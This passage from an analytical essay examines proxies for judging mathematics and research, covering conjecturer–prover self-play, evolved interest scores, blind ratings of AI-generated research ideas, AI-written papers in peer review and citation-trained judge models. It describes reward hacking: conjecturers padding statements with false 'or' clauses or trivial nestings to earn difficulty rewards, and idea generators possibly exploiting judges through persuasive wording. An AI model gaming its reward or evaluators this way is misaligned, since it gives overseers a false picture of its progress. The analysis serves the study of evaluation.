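| Evolved | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved, with a library of reusable parts | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The difference between the two evolved versions is smaller than the variation between runs, but both clearly beat the hand-written scores. Starting from basic arithmetic, the system reached the prime numbers, as AM had done. However, the 24 rediscoveries make up only 13% of the textbook list, and few of them were conjectures.

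The results also show that a good description of important mathematics can be a bad guide for a search. In Gangloff's data, mathematicians were more likely to single out theorems that rest on many layers of earlier results. GPT-4o's functions often rewarded similar qualities, such as long constructions and many connections, and the system went deeper into irrelevant concepts. The best hand-written score instead favoured concepts that took few steps to construct. This may be partly because an introductory textbook contains mostly simple ideas. But depth may also be informative in Mathlib only because people rarely build something deep without a reason.

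Evolution didn't remove this sort of problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the theories their best functions had produced and found that equality scored far too high. Equality is useful at the beginning, but the system kept returning to it and produced many redundant or empty statements.

The test relies on textbook ideas that people selected, so Gangloff's description of such measures as learned from a system's own exploration, independently of what humans select, doesn't quite fit. Human selection makes the test fairly trustworthy, but it also means a new concept as good as the primes would receive no credit.

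### Statements that are barely provable

Other systems use a *conjecturer* that proposes statements and a *prover* that tries to prove them, rather than trying to measure interest directly. Each learns from the other. The conjecturer gets the highest reward for statements that the prover can only just prove, because the prover learns little from easy statements and nothing from impossible ones.

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, tried this with Minimo, a language model that started with no training. They gave it only the axioms of a subject and a grammar that ruled out meaningless statements. Whenever Minimo found a proof, they measured the proof's difficulty by the probability Minimo had assigned to it, and counted the least likely 10% of proofs as hard. They then trained it to propose hard statements. Minimo could also learn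 from failed attempts, for example from a proof that 2 + 1 = 3 that it found while trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0.

After five rounds, Minimo proved more theorems from a logic textbook and from a teaching game about whole numbers, although it had trained on neither. Its longest proofs in group theory grew from 4 steps to 9. But its statements had become harder without becoming better. In group theory, e is the element that changes nothing when you multiply by it, like the number 1. In early rounds Minimo proposed trivial statements like e = e. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that for every g,

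if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

Multiplying by e has no effect, so with the assumption this just says e = e again.

Poesia and colleagues reported the problem themselves and explained that Minimo can't save a theorem or definition for later use. It therefore has to prove everything from the axioms, and its easiest way to make a statement harder is to make it longer.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) applied the same idea in Lean, with a model already trained on a good deal of mathematics. The conjecturer learned from statements that the prover had proved in at least one, but no more than a quarter, of its attempts. The conjecturer's statements also had to pass filters for elegance, and their proofs had to use a given lemma, which kept the statements related to existing theorems.

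Adding a conjecturer helps because a prover that works only on hard problems hardly ever succeeds. At one point in a comparison run without conjectures, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved problems were correct. With a conjecturer, the prover could prove at least 47% of the conjectures. STP eventually proved 28.5% of a large set of problems, compared with 13.2% for the previous best method. However, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tended to cluster around a few topics even when it started from varied theorems.

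### Why the reward favours contrived statements

A statement can be barely provable because it takes a good idea or because it is a mess. Suppose the prover attempts each statement eight times and the reward is

0 if every attempt fails, otherwise 1 − s

where s is the share of attempts that succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The last term is there because the conjecturer earns nothing when all eight attempts fail.

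An easy fact that the prover can prove 90% of the time can be joined with "or" to some false statements. The result is still true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part, but the prover now has to find that part. The rewards below use the simple, invented assumption that the prover picks a part at random.

| Parts joined by "or" | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
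| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 22.5% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.44 |

Adding three false parts to the statement raises the reward more than sixfold but adds no mathematics. As the prover gets better at finding the true part, the conjecturer has to add more false parts to keep the reward high.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result from a long training run. The system worked on 3,323 Lean problems, mostly from school and undergraduate mathematics. For each unsolved problem, the conjecturer proposed a simpler related statement. The reward was nearly the same as the one above, but the easiest 30% of statements also earned nothing. Over 80% of the conjecturer's statements eventually had "or" in their conclusions, compared with under 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The prover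 could solve more and more of these statements, but this didn't help it solve more of the original problems.

### Adding a guide

To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a Guide, a copy of the same language model that rates each new statement:

guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the unsolved problem runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. The guide score is zero if the total is negative or if the complexity is 3 or 4, as when a statement joins several unrelated claims with "or". The conjecturer's reward is the guide score multiplied by the reward for difficulty, so a statement has to do well on both.

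With the Guide, the statements stayed about as short as the original problems and used "or" about as rarely. The prover also did better throughout training. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to estimate what share of the original problems each version would solve if trained indefinitely, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This gain of 1.6 points is small, only slightly above the 1.1 points below which they advise caution.

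Giving the conjecturer an unsolved problem to start from seems to have mattered more than the Guide. When Bailey and colleagues removed both, the conjecturer still produced many difficult statements, but the prover did no better than one trained without conjectures. The prover did better with an untrained conjecturer that received the problems, and better still with a conjecturer trained without a Guide.

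The Guide's criteria are relevance and clarity. Leaving out interest was probably wise, because Mishra and colleagues found that reasoning models rate interest and difficulty almost identically. Asking such a model for interesting statements might mostly reward difficulty a second time.

The Guide is still a proxy, and the conjecturer is trained on its ratings. These stayed high throughout the run, but they would also have stayed high if the conjecturer had found a flaw in them. The conjectures' length and the share of "or" statements can't rule this out, because the Guide directly penalises long and complicated conclusions. Better evidence is that the prover kept solving more of the original problems, including almost 10% of the 1,346 that the best version without conjectures had never solved (though that version had a shorter run). Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will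 need a Guide that also learns, for example from which statements soon led to a solution.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that most theory of self-play concerns opponents, while a conjecturer and a prover cooperate. A chess or Go player gains by exploiting an opponent's bad move, but a prover gains nothing by showing that a statement is uninteresting, so the system needs another way to judge which statements are interesting.

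### Recognising dull mathematics

In nearly all these cases, the researchers found the failure by reading the output. Anyone who has taken a first course in group theory can see that Minimo's prize conjecture is worthless. Bailey and colleagues read the statements from a long test run, looked for faults, and wrote instructions telling the Guide to mark down statements with those faults, so the Guide applied a judgment that people had already made.

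This was harder in one case, when AM focused on numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12 and 60. Lenat didn't know the idea and reportedly learned only later that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied it. He could settle the question by looking in the literature, but that wouldn't work for a concept no human had thought of.

A more capable system could also hide a dull statement without anyone intending it. Poesia and colleagues want future systems to build up their own definitions and lemmas, because deep theories depend on them. Suppose Minimo could call g "balanced" when (g⁻¹)² = e, and call e(e(e(x))) the "closure" of x. Its conjecture would then be that if g is balanced, the closure of (g⁻¹)² is e². This sounds slightly more substantial, and a reader has to expand two definitions to see that it is trivial. With a hundred layers of unfamiliar definitions,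 a reader might never discover that the statement reduces to e = e.

A program could expand the definitions and look for known faults, such as long conclusions or too many uses of "or". It would miss any new kind of fault until somebody recognised it. Expanded length is also a poor guide by itself, because good modern theorems are very long when expanded.

Researchers could instead test whether a system's statements help it solve problems that people chose in advance. This test does not require anyone to understand the statements, and it showed that the conjectures were useless when Bailey and colleagues removed both the Guide and the unsolved problems. But it is much less sensitive than reading the statements. With only the Guide removed, a reader could see that most of the statements had become absurd, yet the estimated share of problems solved fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

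## Research ideas and papers judged before their results are known

In the empirical sciences, even an expert who fully understands an idea may not know whether it is good until someone has tried it. Trying it can take months, so supervisors and funding bodies rate ideas first and pay for only a few experiments. Such ratings are even more necessary for an AI system that can propose thousands of ideas. They are proxies that experiments can later check at greater expense.

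### Rating ideas blind

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas (24 did both). All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, so that someone could test them within a few months.

The competing ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It wrote 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. The same model then ranked these and selected the top few. For a third group, Si chose the best of the agent's ideas himself. A language model rewrote every idea in the same style, and in a small check afterwards, experts distinguished human from AI ideas no better than chance.

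The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas, chosen by the model | AI ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead on novelty held up in every statistical test. The differences in feasibility could easily be due to chance.

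The human ideas were probably not the best these researchers could do. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

The ratings were also very noisy. Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarter of the ideas. The other half agreed with this sorting 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66% of the time at one AI conference and 71.9% at another. The overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but only weakly with feasibility (0.10), so reviewers seem to have given little weight to whether anyone could carry out the idea.

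The agent's ranking was no better. Si and colleagues chose the ranking model because, when given one accepted and one rejected conference paper, it could pick the accepted one 71.4% of the time. On the study's own ideas, it matched the reviewers' sorting only 53.3% of the time. The two figures come from different tests, and no ranker could match the reviewers closely when they hardly agreed with one another. Still, the model's success on finished papers was a poor reason to trust its ranking of ideas.

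### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had people carry out some of these ideas. They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones to 43 researchers, within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

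| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on every measure. The human ideas' overall score fell by 0.6 points, and their other three scores barely fell. The AI ideas' larger drop is statistically significant on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up below the human ones, but that final difference is not significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore shows that the first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

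The first reviewers often wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded. The second group could see whether they had succeeded, and also noticed weak comparisons and high costs. One AI idea had impressed people because it promised a study with native speakers of many languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer then called this a weakness. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way from six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving those six out hardly changed the results.

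A small part of the fall may be regression to the mean, because the 24 AI ideas first scored 5.65 for excitement, 0.2 to 0.5 points above the averages for AI ideas in the original study. People also spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours) than on the human ones (113 hours). But reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and found both groups about equally faithful to the original ideas.

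### How close this is to a test of the proxy

The company with the exam should have run an experiment much like this one. Experts rated human and AI ideas on the same scale, and a later check tested those ratings. On average, the ratings of human ideas held up well. Anyone who had calibrated the scale on human ideas and then applied it to the AI ideas would have overestimated the AI ideas by between one and two points on most measures.

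The AI ideas were not in the superhuman range, though. Their average ratings were between 5 and 6, while some human ideas scored 7. The optimisation pressure was also mild, since the agent selected only 4 to 11 of about 200 distinct ideas per topic, using a ranker whose rankings barely matched the reviewers'. The failure is closer to Burden's point about construct validity, that a test can work in one population and not in another. If ratings can be this misleading for ordinary ideas, there is little reason to trust them for ideas optimised to score far higher.

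The ratings may also have worked poorly for human ideas. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement, it was 0.21 and −0.32. There were too few ideas to clearly distinguish any of these correlations from zero or to rule out a moderate correlation. The ratings may have been accurate on average for human ideas while giving almost no information about which ones were good.

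The final scores in the later check are still opinions, although the reviewers saw experimental results. The study covers only prompting methods, and its ideas came from a 2024 model. A current model might propose more realistic experiments, or it might be better at making an idea sound exciting.

### Machine-written papers in peer review

Some AI companies have sent whole papers to peer review instead. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises these submissions. Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Intology reported that the main ACL conference that year had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people had helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

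A single acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality because reviewers disagree so much. In two experiments, the NeurIPS conference gave the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Luck affects whether people's papers are accepted too, but each paper takes a person months of work, so nobody can submit very many. A system can produce papers with much less work. Suppose each of its papers has a 10% chance of acceptance. A company that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and it need not mention the rejections. This is the same problem as reporting the best of many attempts on an exam. It makes acceptance a weaker sign of quality even if reviewers judge machine-written papers as accurately as human ones.

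### Asking the people who know the answer

Kirgis and colleagues used stricter judges. They gave an AI agent one research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, then had an author of each paper grade the agent's own paper on that question. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model expects. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to powerful processors for each question.

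Both authors rejected the work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had chosen their data badly and drawn conclusions the experiments didn't support, one of which an author called "a huge leap". The agents did do all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped these hypotheses after small, weak tests, settled on less interesting ones and finished with over half of the model budget unspent.

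The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance but mostly returned a "weak reject", which was milder than the authors' verdicts. An outside tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight. The agents responded to serious objections mainly by adding caveats.

This isn't evidence that the agents fooled anyone, because Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the reviews, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the data went against them. It is also weak evidence that AI reviewers can recognise poor research, since a program that rejected every paper would have done just as well on these two papers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written reviews overemphasised technical validity and underemphasised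 novelty compared with experts' reviews.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at runaway speed. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same problems. Stronger models released since then may do better. The method will work only as long as the original authors can tell whether an answer is better than their own.

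### Learning taste from citations

Few researchers can spend days grading one paper, so some have tried to train models to judge papers instead. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines "scientific taste" as the ability to judge and propose promising ideas, which is close to what Gangloff studied in mathematicians' choices of theorems. The team trained judge models on about 720,000 pairs of papers, with each pair drawn from the same field and period. A judge sees only the two papers' titles, abstracts and dates, and has to pick the one with more citations. Its answer counts as correct only if it picks that paper in both orders of presentation.

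Their best judge, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of 1,000 held-out pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, with no special training, scored 81.6%. The trained judge did about as well (83.1%) on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, and it also predicted which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores (88.5%), so it had learned more than which old papers were famous. The task was made easier by the large difference in citations between the two papers in each training pair.

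Those tests use existing papers. Tong and colleagues also trained a model to propose new ideas that a smaller version of the judge preferred. When three other language models voted on which ideas had more potential, the trained model's ideas beat the original model's in 81.5% of cases.

Most of that gain doesn't seem to come from taste, though. When Tong and colleagues used a judge with no citation training, which was right on only 58.1% of pairs, the resulting ideas still won 73% of the votes. Since 50% would mean no improvement, nearly three quarters of the gain appeared without citation training. The share was about three fifths on papers from later in the year. Perhaps any judge scores more detailed or confident ideas higher, and the voting models do too. Tong and colleagues point out that nobody carried out the ideas.

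Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, gave their judge the harder task of sorting computer science papers into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to over 40, after reading only a research goal and an idea. The judge chose the right class 48% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing, and was at most one class away in 90.6% of cases.

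They then used the judge to train an idea generator and compared its output with ideas that people had published for the same goals. The share of its ideas that counted as impactful rose from 31% to 52%, although an earlier stage of training, in which the generator imitated published ideas, had lowered the share to 27%. The drop may have occurred because the published ideas included many that hardly anyone cited, or because the evaluation favours something other than what successful papers have in common.

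Persuasive wording is one likely way to exploit such judges. *TIGER* (2026), which trains idea generators on the taste of individual researchers, therefore has a separate model reword each idea neutrally before the judge scores it. This keeps persuasive wording from influencing the score, but a neutrally worded idea can still include an experiment that nobody could afford.

The missing test is to have researchers carry out ideas that a generator produced before and after its training, and compare the results. Si and colleagues paid each researcher $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and $50 for each review. At those rates, a blind trial of 20 ideas from each version of the generator would cost around $115,000, not counting computing. That is expensive for a university group but not for a large AI company.

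### Citations under human pressure

People were already making citation counts less reliable. In *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, Fire and Guestrin (2019) examined more than 120 million papers and argued that Goodhart's law applied to publishing metrics. Researchers were publishing far more papers, and the papers were shorter and had more authors. Longer reference lists and self-citation had also raised citation counts, so a given number of papers or citations meant less than it once had.

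Some of this would have happened even if no one had tried to raise their counts. Large experiments need many authors, and online search makes it easier to find papers to cite. But universities hire and promote people partly on these counts, which gives researchers a reason to raise them. Human researchers produced this distortion without any AI system, though each could publish only a limited number of papers.

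Tong and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing papers from the same field and period, since general citation inflation raises both counts. Their judge also improved on pairs linked to the same faculty member. These controls don't remove the effect of fashion, so an idea generator can still raise its predicted citations by proposing popular topics. Those predictions would be correct, but a thousand similar proposals would not each be as valuable as the first.

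### Ideas that passed a test

AI systems may still have good scientific ideas. Systems such as Robin and Google's AI co-scientist have proposed new uses for existing drugs and new targets for treatment, and researchers have confirmed some of these proposals in the laboratory, where results don't depend on how exciting a proposal sounded. But Si and colleagues note that earlier projects of this kind tested only one or two AI ideas each, too few to estimate how often such ideas work.

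Engineering offers many more tests. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human results on a measurable goal, such as training a small language model faster without making it worse. In these cases, a program can try thousands of ideas and measure each one, so nobody has to guess which are promising. The measured speed is also very nearly what the engineers want, although measuring it, like checking a proof in Lean, doesn't show whether the goal was worth pursuing.

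Even when an idea passes its test, people can disagree about what the result shows about the AI model. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme system, and a university group replies that it had studied the enzyme system for years and shared its findings with the model.

Both accounts could be true, because "helped" doesn't mean that the model worked alone, and scientists routinely make real contributions by building on other people's unpublished data. But if the group had already found most of the answer, the discovery would be much weaker evidence of the model's ability to choose a promising idea. Laboratory work can establish what an enzyme does, but settling who deserves the credit would require a record of what the group told the model and what the model added.
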